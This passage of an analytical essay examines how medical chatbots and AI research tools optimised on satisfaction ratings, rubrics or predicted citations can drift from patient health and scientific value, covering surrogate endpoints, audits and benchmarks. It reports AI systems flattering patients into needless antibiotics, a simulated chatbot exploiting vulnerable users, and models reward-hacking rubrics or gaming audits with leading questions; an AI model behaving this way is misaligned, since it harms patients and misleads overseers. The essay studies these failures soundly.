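A correlation of just 0.01 cuts the advantage from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. The calculation also assumes that clinicians are right on average, but they probably aren't about antibiotics. In a study by Martinez and colleagues, online doctors prescribed them in 66% of visits for respiratory infections, and averaging would not remove an upward bias that most doctors share.

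Relying on one model widens the range of possible outcomes but doesn't increase the expected error, because a bias drawn at random is as likely to be three points too low as three points too high. Patients spread evenly across the 19 models in *SycoEval-EM* would get the antibiotics they asked for about 38% of the time. If everyone used the same model, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Optimising for satisfaction makes the risk worse because it pushes the bias in the direction that patients reward.

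These errors also cancel only in the total. A patient with untreated pneumonia is not helped when another doctor prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Variety helps individual patients mainly because a second opinion can correct the first. If two doctors each miss an illness 10% of the time, independently, both miss it in only 1% of cases. If a model also misses it 10% of the time, asking that model the same question twice may leave the risk close to 10%.

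Computer scientists call reliance on one system by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. It proves that the firms can make worse hires overall when both adopt the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters. This can happen because the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, including any mistakes in the ranking, instead of getting a fresh judgement of the remaining applicants from its own recruiters.

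Switching to another company's chatbot helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *SycoEval-EM* is more encouraging, since its models differed enormously in how often they gave in to pressure. Models may share many factual mistakes but fewer habits under pressure, which depend more on how each developer trained them.

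In research, a shared error would lead many scientists to pursue the same mistaken or merely fashionable idea. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but usually brought their own idea when they were working on a specific question. If the model had learned to prefer ideas with high predicted citations, it could pass that preference on to all the scientists who asked it for ideas.

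Some evidence suggests that AI already narrows research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. Successful scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI. The study's definition of AI includes older machine learning methods that do not propose ideas, so the narrowing may have more to do with where data are plentiful than with what chatbots recommend.

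### Selection

Developers can also use higher throughput to generate more candidates for each output, which strengthens selection on the score, but slowly. When errors are light-tailed, the winner's expected score grows roughly with the square root of log n, as in the best-of-n calculation. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises it from 3.85 standard deviations above average to 4.86, an increase of only about a quarter, whereas a hundredfold increase in the number of outputs multiplies harm by 100.

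The damage depends on the number of candidates per output, not the total number of outputs. A chatbot that writes one draft for each of 10 million patients involves no best-of-n selection, whereas a research system that writes a million ideas and passes one to a laboratory involves a great deal.

Rare faults are the exception to this slow growth. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, and such a candidate always wins. With ten candidates, the chance that the winner exploits the flaw is 0.01%. With 10,000 it is about 10%, and with a million close to 100%. Until it nears certainty, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates, as harm from volume does.

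Researchers can select on a score without a reward model by running many statistical tests and publishing the significant results. When there is no real association, a test at the usual threshold still gives a positive result 5% of the time. Someone who tests 20 foods unrelated to a disease has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and 1,000 such tests would produce about 50. Public health datasets make this easy because they contain hundreds of variables and have already been collected.

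Researchers in Aberystwyth and Surrey found many papers that seem to fit this pattern. According to Aberystwyth University's *AI fuels surge in questionable health research, study warns* (2025), they examined 341 papers from the past decade that used NHANES, an American survey of health and nutrition, to link a single factor to a single health condition. The papers often ignored other possible causes and often did not correct for the number of tests. More than half, 190, appeared in the first nine months of 2024.

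The pattern extends beyond NHANES. A later analysis, which the GRADE Working Group (2026) summarises, identified nine public datasets as likely targets for formulaic papers and estimated that about 11,577 more papers used them in 2025 than earlier trends predicted. Titles had also become more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 69% of titles of papers based on CDC WONDER, a US government health database, up from 20% in 2022. These changes suggest the use of templates and AI tools but don't prove it, and the excess will include some sound research. But researchers who write formulaic papers need only a publishable result, and a false positive meets that need equally well.

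### Feedback

Outputs can also alter the score that developers use to judge later outputs. Every mass-produced paper has a reference list, for example, so it raises the citation counts of other papers. Peter Degen and colleagues noticed this when one of their papers, on a statistical method for analysing disease rates by age and year of birth, suddenly began to gain citations. Most came from papers that authors at Chinese institutions had written using the Global Burden of Disease database, a public collection of estimates of illness and death worldwide.

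*Paper mill or paper mine?* examined the full text of 713 articles, compared the figures in 180, and concluded that no single *paper mill* (a company that sells authorship of mass-produced papers) was responsible. Many of the authors seemed to be working independently with shared tools, possibly including a Guangzhou company's software, which combines AI writing with ready-made code for particular databases. The researchers could not confirm which software the authors had used, because more than 99% had not published their code.

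The method had not improved when its citations surged, but a model trained on the new counts would still learn to rate papers like this one as unusually valuable. If it then steered researchers towards similar work, their papers would add more citations of the same kind. The episode is also an example of shared error, since unconnected authors produced similar papers because they had similar tools.

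Language models can affect citation counts more directly by choosing the references. Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest references for 10,000 papers and found that it consistently favoured work that was already highly cited (*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, 2025). This adds to the preferential attachment among human authors.

Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, have 60 and 40 citations. If authors cite them in proportion to their existing counts, A's share stays at 60% on average. Now suppose that language models choose half of all new references and pick the more cited paper 90% of the time. By the time the papers have 400 citations between them, A's share will be about 75%, and it will keep rising towards 90%.

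If the models chose only a tenth of the references, A's share would still approach 90%, but more slowly. Authors who read both papers and judge them on merit would keep it lower. Higher throughput doesn't change the final share, but the share gets there sooner because citations accumulate faster.

Ratings can feed back in a similar way. A flattering chatbot will tend to keep users who enjoy flattery and lose those it irritates, so the ratings for the next round of training may come from people who are easier to flatter. Patients who get antibiotics on request may also come to expect them and rate a later refusal more harshly. If each round of training raised the rate of needless prescriptions by a tenth, the rate would be about 2.6 times as high after ten rounds. No study has measured this rate in a real product, but in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a nearly harmless chatbot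 became harmful within a few rounds.

Developers can break some of these loops by keeping data out of training. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets American users connect their medical records. IT之家 reports that the company has promised not to train its foundation models on those records or the related conversations. This removes one way patients' reactions could shape a later model, but a company could still choose between versions according to how much people like or use them.

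### Learning from millions of cases

High throughput also makes errors easier to measure. To tell a 13% rate of needless prescriptions from a 10% rate with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 1,800 consultations at each rate. A doctor who sees 300 respiratory infections a year would take six years to reach that number, while a chatbot with 10 million such consultations a year would take less than two hours.

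Correction can be just as fast. A developer can change a shared model for everyone at once, while thousands of clinicians have to change their habits one by one. In the example with 300,000 needless prescriptions a year, finding and fixing the fault within a month would limit the total to about 25,000. OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update within days, which shows that such a quick correction is realistic.

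This is a strong argument for shared models, but it depends on somebody measuring the right thing. A chatbot's ratings are recorded automatically, but someone has to check whether a prescription was needed, and may have to wait weeks for the outcome. OpenAI acted quickly because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the product. An increase of three prescriptions in every hundred would be impossible to spot from any single conversation, and the ratings might even improve. The developer also can't correct copies of a model that hospitals or users have downloaded.

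Whether more output helps or harms depends largely on whether checking keeps up with production. In research, it does not seem to. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions and substantial time spent verifying AI outputs.

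The researchers conclude that the bottleneck has moved to experiments and validation. The figures are scientists' own estimates, and Google, which led the study, sells AI to scientists, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate this problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also contrasts the heavy use of AI with its limited help in the laboratory.

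A backlog of untested ideas matters because scientists have to choose what to test, and the longer the backlog, the more that choice depends on a proxy. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year. With 200 ideas, it can test half of them, so a poor ranking method does little harm. With 20,000 ideas, it can test only one in 200, so the ranking almost entirely determines which ideas get tested.

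Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and value, the longer list still raises the average value of the tested ideas, from 0.40 standard deviations above the mean to 1.45. The laboratory gains from the extra ideas as long as the score still tracks value among the highest-scoring ones. If a generator has learned to write abstracts that merely look citable, the score stops tracking value among those ideas, and the laboratory may spend its year testing the most persuasive ideas instead of the most valuable.

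How far checking lags behind production varies by field. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often verify a candidate solution with little computation as soon as a model has written it. Generating huge numbers of candidates works well there, and has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and usually answers only part of the question. A medical or biological system can therefore produce outputs far faster than anyone can learn whether they were right, so ratings and predicted citations are the only scores available at the same speed.

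## Checking satisfaction against health

When the outcome that matters takes years to appear or is very rare, medical researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker or cheaper measurement that should predict it. *Accounting for treatment by center interaction in sample size determinations* describes a trial of pessaries, devices meant to prevent premature birth. The investigators wanted to know whether babies would be healthier, but measuring that directly would have required a prohibitively large trial, so they planned to count premature births and estimate the effect on babies' health from an earlier study that linked the two.

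A company that compares versions of a medical chatbot by their ratings is using satisfaction as a surrogate endpoint for health. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which this is safe, and satisfaction is unlikely to meet them.

### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to predict the outcome and also capture the treatment's entire effect on it. If H is a patient's health, S the satisfaction score and Z the version of the chatbot, the second requirement is

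P(H | S, Z) = P(H | S)

This means that once researchers know a patient's rating, knowing which version the patient used tells them nothing more about the patient's health.

The invented clinic with 1,000 consultations, described earlier, fails this test if good care stands in for health. Originally, 52% of its five-star consultations involved good care. If it granted every request for antibiotics, the figure would fall to 47%, so a five-star rating would be a weaker sign of good care.

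The clinic also illustrates the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Good care at the clinic earns more five-star ratings than poor care. But granting every request raises the clinic's ratings while reducing the number of patients who receive good care from 500 to 450.

Patients have died because of this paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it for that effect because people with these irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

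*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) stresses that a measure can correlate strongly with the outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it. One reason is that something unmeasured, such as how mild the illness was, may influence both.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out. Applied to a new version of a chatbot, they are:

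- Patients who give higher ratings tend to be healthier, whichever version they used.
- The new version earns at least as large a share of ratings above any given level as the old one.
- Among patients who give the same rating, those who used the new version are at least as healthy.

Under these conditions, average health can't fall, because the new version can only move patients towards ratings that go with better health, and patients at each rating are on average at least as healthy as before. A company can check the condition about the share of high ratings from its ratings alone. The condition that fails in the clinic compares patients who gave the same rating, and checking it requires health data from people who used the new version.

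A company therefore can't validate its ratings once and keep relying on them. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) examines the equivalent problem in drug research, where one study measured both the surrogate and the outcome but the next measures only the surrogate. Each retrained chatbot is like a new drug, since it may have learned a new way to earn the same ratings.

Prentice's standard is probably too strict for everyday use, because few medical surrogates would meet it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic. Good averages can hide harm to a minority. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even if it makes nobody's surrogate worse and improving a person's surrogate never harms them. Similarly, the chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users got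 high ratings from those users.

### How many consultations to audit

The most direct check is an audit, in which clinicians read a random sample of consultations and judge whether the advice was harmful. Suppose they review 400 and find harm in 12, or 3%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) = 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.3% to 4.7%. That is precise enough to rule out a disaster, but not to show whether the latest update made things worse.

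To detect a rise from 3% to 4%, the company has to compare two periods. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of consultations needed in each period is

7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300

where 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and power. At ten minutes per consultation, this would take almost 900 hours of clinicians' time per period. Reviewers' mistakes add to the work. If they catch 80% of harmful consultations and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the apparent rise shrinks to 0.8 points and the number needed grows to about 9,100.

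A company can save much of this effort by giving the old and new versions the same patient messages and reviewing only the answers in which the medical advice changed. If the advice changed in 5% of cases, reviewing 400 changed answers covers about 8,000 messages. This works best for single answers, because in a longer conversation the patient's next message depends on what the chatbot just wrote.

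Random sampling works poorly when the harm falls on a small group. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 400 contains only about eight of them. Auditors should therefore *oversample* by risk, reviewing a larger share of the consultations where they expect harm, such as when a patient asks for a particular drug.

Suppose such consultations make up a tenth of the total but include 80% of the affected users. If auditors review 200 of them and 200 of the rest, they will see about 33 affected users instead of eight. To estimate the overall harm rate, they weight the high-risk group by 0.1 and the rest by 0.9. If harm occurs in 12% of high-risk consultations and 2% of the others, the overall estimate is still 3%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. The auditors lose very little precision and learn far more about the people most likely to be harmed.

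Oversampling helps only if auditors know which groups to oversample. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to identify vulnerable users by their favourite colour, which auditors would be unlikely to check. Part of every audit sample should therefore be random.

A chatbot can also game an audit, especially if the audit results become a training reward. It might learn to ask leading questions until the transcript appears to justify an antibiotic. Reviewers would then approve the prescription without knowing whether the patient had the symptoms in the transcript. To reduce this risk, a company could keep the audit results out of training and follow up with some of the patients.

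### Choosing what to count as health

A company that wants to replace ratings also has to decide what to measure instead. The best-known example of why this matters is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It ranked patients by their predicted healthcare costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

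The algorithm already predicted costs well, so making it more accurate would not have helped. Obermeyer's team worked with the algorithm's developer to change the *label*, the quantity it learned to predict, to a combination of costs and health. At a given score, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients fell by 84%. The change took little work because medical records already listed patients' conditions. But a count of recorded conditions is also a proxy for health. Clinics can raise it by recording more diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are.

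The developer of a medical chatbot could similarly change the label, for example to whether a patient needs emergency care within a week. Survey questions about what happened in the consultation would also be better than star ratings.

The people who build and use medical AI do not agree on what it should optimise. Oxford research published in April 2026 drew on interviews with 11 clinicians who use AI in their work and ten AI developers. The developers prioritised efficiency, such as treating more patients and reducing errors, while the clinicians also stressed the doctor-patient relationship. The researchers consider this lack of a shared aim an ethical blind spot, and warn that AI may entrench a narrow idea of efficiency that puts process measures ahead of what matters to patients.

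The study's 21 interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but the disagreement affects how a company should use satisfaction scores. If a good relationship is part of good care, satisfaction is partly a goal in its own right, and a company would lose something by discarding it. Health and trust would then need separate scores, because a combined score would let a pleasant manner offset a wrong treatment.

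### Checklists written by clinicians

Many developers now grade medical answers with a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for a particular conversation. The best-known collection is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 realistic conversations and roughly 48,000 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model does the grading, so most of the cost is in writing the criteria. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 example answers as part of this work. The work also includes a successor called HealthBench Professional.

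HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for its later o3 model. Newer results need some care, because OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores after finding a misconfiguration in its tests, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In another OpenAI comparison, a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time. All these scores measure what doctors think of an answer, or what a model predicts they would think, rather than whether a patient got better.

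Models trained on the criteria can also learn to game them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using an accurate grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. When given the rubric, they rated the trained model's answer better on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they rated the original model's answer better on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

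Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics reward answers too much for adding content. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria an answer could meet by including something, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The imbalance in HealthBench is smaller, at 76% to 22.5%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

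*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to the arithmetic. Most rubric rewards are weighted sums:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to tell the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this advice but meets the other nine criteria scores 0.9. One that includes it and meets five others scores only 0.6, even though it might save the patient's life.

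To see what such a reward encourages, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the reward. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the main decision was right and clear fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

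Shortening the answers by 42% did not change the physician-based score, but the score rose to 36.8 when the researchers grouped related criteria and awarded points only if an answer met the whole group and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The detailed score reached 35.0. The untrained model still did far better on the physicians' criteria, which the researchers attribute partly to its cautious answers. These avoided mistakes but left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

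Both experiments used small models, so larger models may behave differently, and language models did the final judging. But the results give developers a reason to keep some physician-written criteria out of training. In both experiments, anyone who tracked only the training criteria would have seen the score rise and missed the decline.

Some medical benchmarks do not rely on rubrics. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* combines tests of how well models know medicine, reason over long records, do office tasks and avoid inventing facts. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 65, and Gemini 4 Neon is second with 60. The index is independent of the companies whose models it ranks, but it does not measure patients' satisfaction or their health.

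### Scoring the whole consultation

A model can skip an important question and still guess the right diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also scores how the model reaches its diagnosis. It has 333 clinician-written cases, each with a simulated patient. The model has 32 turns to question the patient, use tools such as laboratory orders, and record a diagnosis. To pass, it must make the correct diagnosis, ask about every essential topic, use every required tool and keep to any special limits on its actions.

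| Model | Passed everything | Correct diagnosis | All required tools | Essential topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% |

GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-6 Astra made the correct diagnosis almost equally often, but Astra passed nearly seven times as many cases. Comparing only their diagnoses would have hidden this difference.

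The low pass rates do not mean that the models mishandled 70% of the patients. Fang and colleagues give no pass rate for human doctors, who might also skip some of the required tools. The limit on turns also affects the pass rate. On a sample of 50 cases, Grok 4.7's pass rate rose from 22% to 50% with a higher limit, but was 30% with no limit.

The tool check is also easy to game. It tests only whether the required tools are named in the record, not whether their results were useful. A typical case offers about 11 tools and requires six, so a model could usually pass this check by using every tool offered. Needless tests would use up some turns but would not lower the score unless the case specifically forbade them. In one case, a small model passed every check even though parts of its conversation were incoherent. KlinikeBench also does not score whether a model resists patients who demand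 the wrong treatment, which *SycoEval-EM* tests.

Running the benchmark costs about $0.30 per case with Claude Opus 5 and $1.09 with GPT-6 Astra, not counting the simulated patient and the judge. The larger expense was the time of the 35 clinicians who wrote and revised the cases.

Fang and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare two training rewards. They first had a model with 4 billion parameters imitate 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models. They then trained one copy with a reward for the diagnosis alone and another with

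reward = (2 × diagnosis + tools + limits + topics) / 5

where topics is the share of essential topics covered and each of the other terms is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The table shows the results on 50 cases that they had kept out of training.

| Stage | Passed everything | Correct diagnosis | All required tools | Essential topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 26% | 3% | 39.7% |
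| After imitation | 8% | 39% | 33% | 77.5% |
| Then rewarded for diagnosis only | 10% | 44% | 32% | 76.8% |
| Then rewarded for all four parts | 6% | 42% | 32% | 73.1% |

Imitation clearly helped. The differences between the two rewards are too small to mean anything, because a single case accounts for two percentage points. The comparison also covers only 30 of a planned 315 training steps, and over-optimisation often appears later, so these results don't show that rewarding the diagnosis alone is harmless.

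The combined reward has the same weakness as the medical rubrics. A consultation that ends in the wrong diagnosis but meets every other requirement scores 0.6, while one with the right diagnosis and nothing else scores 0.4. Multiplying the four parts, as the benchmark's pass rule does, would prevent this, but a weak model would then get almost no reward to learn from.

### Outcomes from real patients

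Simulated patients never recover or get worse, so some studies have followed real ones. The fullest so far, the Boston clinic study of AMIE by Brodeur and colleagues, recorded both satisfaction and final diagnoses. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 also attended their appointment. Most patients rated the conversation favourably on nearly every question. The doctors who reviewed the transcripts gave even higher ratings on the questions that both groups answered.

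However, the satisfaction scores reflect the supervision as well as the chatbot, because a physician watched each chat live and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the survey. No chat met the criteria for stopping it early. Brodeur and colleagues mention three chats in which the supervisor added or corrected something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number as high as six. Patients who use a chatbot at home have nobody to correct its errors before they rate it.

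The diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE either. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The clinicians who saw the patients had access to AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, which may have influenced them. AMIE did somewhat better in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, though the 52 may have been easier.

A developer could also raise this kind of accuracy score by making the list longer. AMIE's first suggestion was correct in 56% of cases, one of its first three in 75%, and one of its first seven in 90%. A long list is less useful to a patient and may lead to unnecessary tests. When reviewers compared AMIE with the clinicians, the researchers cut both lists to the same length. The reviewers found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, but they judged the clinicians' treatment plans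 more practical and more cost-effective.

The study can't show whether satisfied patients got more accurate advice, because AMIE's list missed the final diagnosis in only ten cases, far too few to compare with the ratings. The study also used only one version of the chatbot, so it can't show whether a version that pleases patients more would serve them worse.

That would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to two versions and records both satisfaction and health. It would need about 680 patients per version to detect a fall in diagnostic accuracy from 90% to 85%, with the same threshold and power as in the audit. In total, that is roughly 14 times as many patients as in the Boston study, which needed seven physicians to supervise its chats.

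## Checking citations against scientific value

Medical records usually show a patient's final diagnosis within weeks, but a research idea can wait years for a fair test. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the value of an idea as "only weakly observable" when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments nobody has run. Developers can still improve on raw citation counts. The easiest checks adjust the count, and the most direct one is to carry out the idea, which can take a researcher more than a hundred hours.

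### Better citation measures

Comparing papers only within the same field and year, as Tong and colleagues did, still gives a January paper a head start over a December one. Xin and colleagues adjust for age more precisely. They group papers that appeared within three months of each other, convert each paper's count to a daily rate and scale it to the age of the oldest paper in the group:

adjusted citations = (citations / age in days) × age of the oldest paper

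Suppose paper A has 40 citations after 200 days and paper B has 30 after 120 days. Scaled to 200 days, A's count stays at 40 and B's rises to 50, so B ranks first. This adjustment removes most of the advantage older papers have. Some probably remains, because a new paper gains few citations until other researchers have had time to write papers that cite it.

If evaluators adjust for field by dividing each paper's citation count by the field's average, the average paper in every field gets the same score, even if researchers in one field are pursuing a worthless question. The adjustment also doesn't discount bought citations.

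Sorting citations by purpose could help check citation counts against scientific value. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), a language model classified the references in recent computer science papers. It labelled each cited work as an inspiration, a competitor, or something less important, such as a standard reference in the field, based on how often the paper cited the work, in which sections, and the wording of the surrounding sentences. The 746 papers in the final collection averaged only 2.8 influential references each.

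Counting only influential citations would exclude most courtesy citations and make long lists of irrelevant references worth much less to the people who buy them. But a paper mill could respond by having a language model write that each article "builds directly on" its customers' work. Raw counts are also hard to give up. Sinhahajari and colleagues themselves used them to select the most cited tenth of papers in each subfield for their study.

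The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions to judge a paper on its own merits rather than by the journal that published it. The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, says that numbers should support expert judgement rather than replace it, and recommends using several indicators because a single one invites gaming. Training a generator only on predicted citations goes against both of the manifesto's recommendations.

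### Comparing ideas with later papers

Developers can avoid waiting years for results by testing a system on the past. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, asked a language model for research ideas, allowed it to look up only papers from before June 2023, and compared its ideas with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. An idea matches a paper if software rates the two texts as similar enough. Each matching paper then receives an impact score:

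impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Here citations are scaled from 0 for the least cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most cited. Venue is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its highest-scoring match, or 0 if nothing matches.

Jiang tested 200 ideas, half from a system that started from an existing paper and looked up related work, and half from the same language model given only a topic. An LLM judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but their average HindSight scores were 0.297 and 0.119, a 2.5-fold difference.

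Most of that difference comes from how often the ideas matched anything. With the literature search, 81% of ideas had a match, compared with 42% without it. Among ideas that matched, the averages were much closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28. Starting from a real paper probably made the ideas more specific, and so easier to match, whether or not they were better. The gap also depends on how similar a match has to be, and ranged from 1.1-fold to 3.8-fold across the thresholds Jiang tried.

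Citations seem to have contributed little to a typical score, despite their 60% weight. The median for the system with literature search was 0.403, almost certainly 0.4 for the venue and 0.003 for citations. A few papers with enormous counts probably stretch the scale so far that an ordinary paper scores close to zero. A typical score therefore mainly shows that an idea resembled a paper at a leading conference, and DORA warns against judging work by where it appeared.

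Some of the test's answers may also have been in the language model's training data, which ran to December 2023 and so could have included papers from the first six months of the test period. One of Jiang's examples of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method posted in August 2023 that has 1,397 citations.

Among the ideas from the system with literature search, those that the LLM judge rated more novel had lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). For the other 100 ideas the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but even a perfect judge of novelty could produce a negative correlation, because the score depends on how closely an idea resembles papers other people wrote.

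An idea that nobody else pursues within 30 months scores zero, as Mendel's would have. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and considers it an acceptable trade-off. The bias would matter more if a developer used the score as a training reward, since a generator could raise its score by proposing whatever many researchers were about to do. The citations also belong to the matching paper, whose authors had to make the idea work. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) similarly treats the measures in AI Idea Bench, another benchmark that uses citations, as evidence about the associated papers.

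### Asking scientists

Scientists can judge an idea before anyone tests it. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, researchers invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints between them to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Each participant rated five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and rated their own willingness to pursue them. The researchers got usable ratings from 5,259 scientists.

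LLM judges were a poor substitute for these scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ones harshly. The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 for one judge, 6.67 to 4.36 for another).

Sinhahajari and colleagues found a similar split when they compared 50 research questions from published papers with questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background. Two experts, who did not know the source, judged the published question less obvious, one in 78% of pairs and the other in 56%. Two LLM judges favoured GPT-5.5's question, one in 82% of pairs and the other in 52%. The experts agreed in only 60% of cases, so their verdicts are uncertain too.

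The biology reward model that the researchers trained on these ratings also identified the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel in 69% of pairs, and the more feasible one in 62%. The researchers compare this with the 61% rate at which independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. But the reviewers' figure measures agreement between different people about whole papers, while the model's figures measure how well it predicted one scientist's ranking of several hypotheses about the same puzzle.

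Scientists' ratings are also a proxy and have their own biases. Participants were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the hypotheses, even when they rated them just as highly. All participants knew that an AI had written the hypotheses. A generator rewarded for such ratings could learn to propose safe extensions of what scientists in each field already believe.

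*TIGER* and IdeaReward show two ways to turn human judgement into a reward. For *TIGER*, two PhD students each rated 2,000 ideas, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each student's ratings. These models correctly predicted the preferences of the student they were trained on in 77% and 75% of pairs. Accuracy was only 54% to 67% for models trained on the ratings of three language models.

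*TIGER* also has safeguards against some faults seen in citation-trained generators. A language model rewrites each idea in neutral wording before the reward model scores it, so that promotional phrases affect the score less. A second model deducts points for faults such as presenting expected outcomes as established results. When the researchers compared the full system with a version without this quality check, an LLM judge preferred the full system's idea in 69 of 76 pairs.

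The evidence from people is more limited. The two students preferred their own system's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older model, in 36 of 60 pairs, a result that could be due to chance. The researchers say assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

Xin and colleagues trained their model, IdeaReward, on a mix of signals, so an idea's score depends only partly on citations. In a check of 200 examples, people's preferences between ideas agreed with the review or citation outcomes 84.5% of the time. This supports using such outcomes when the gap between two papers is large, as it was in most of the team's data.

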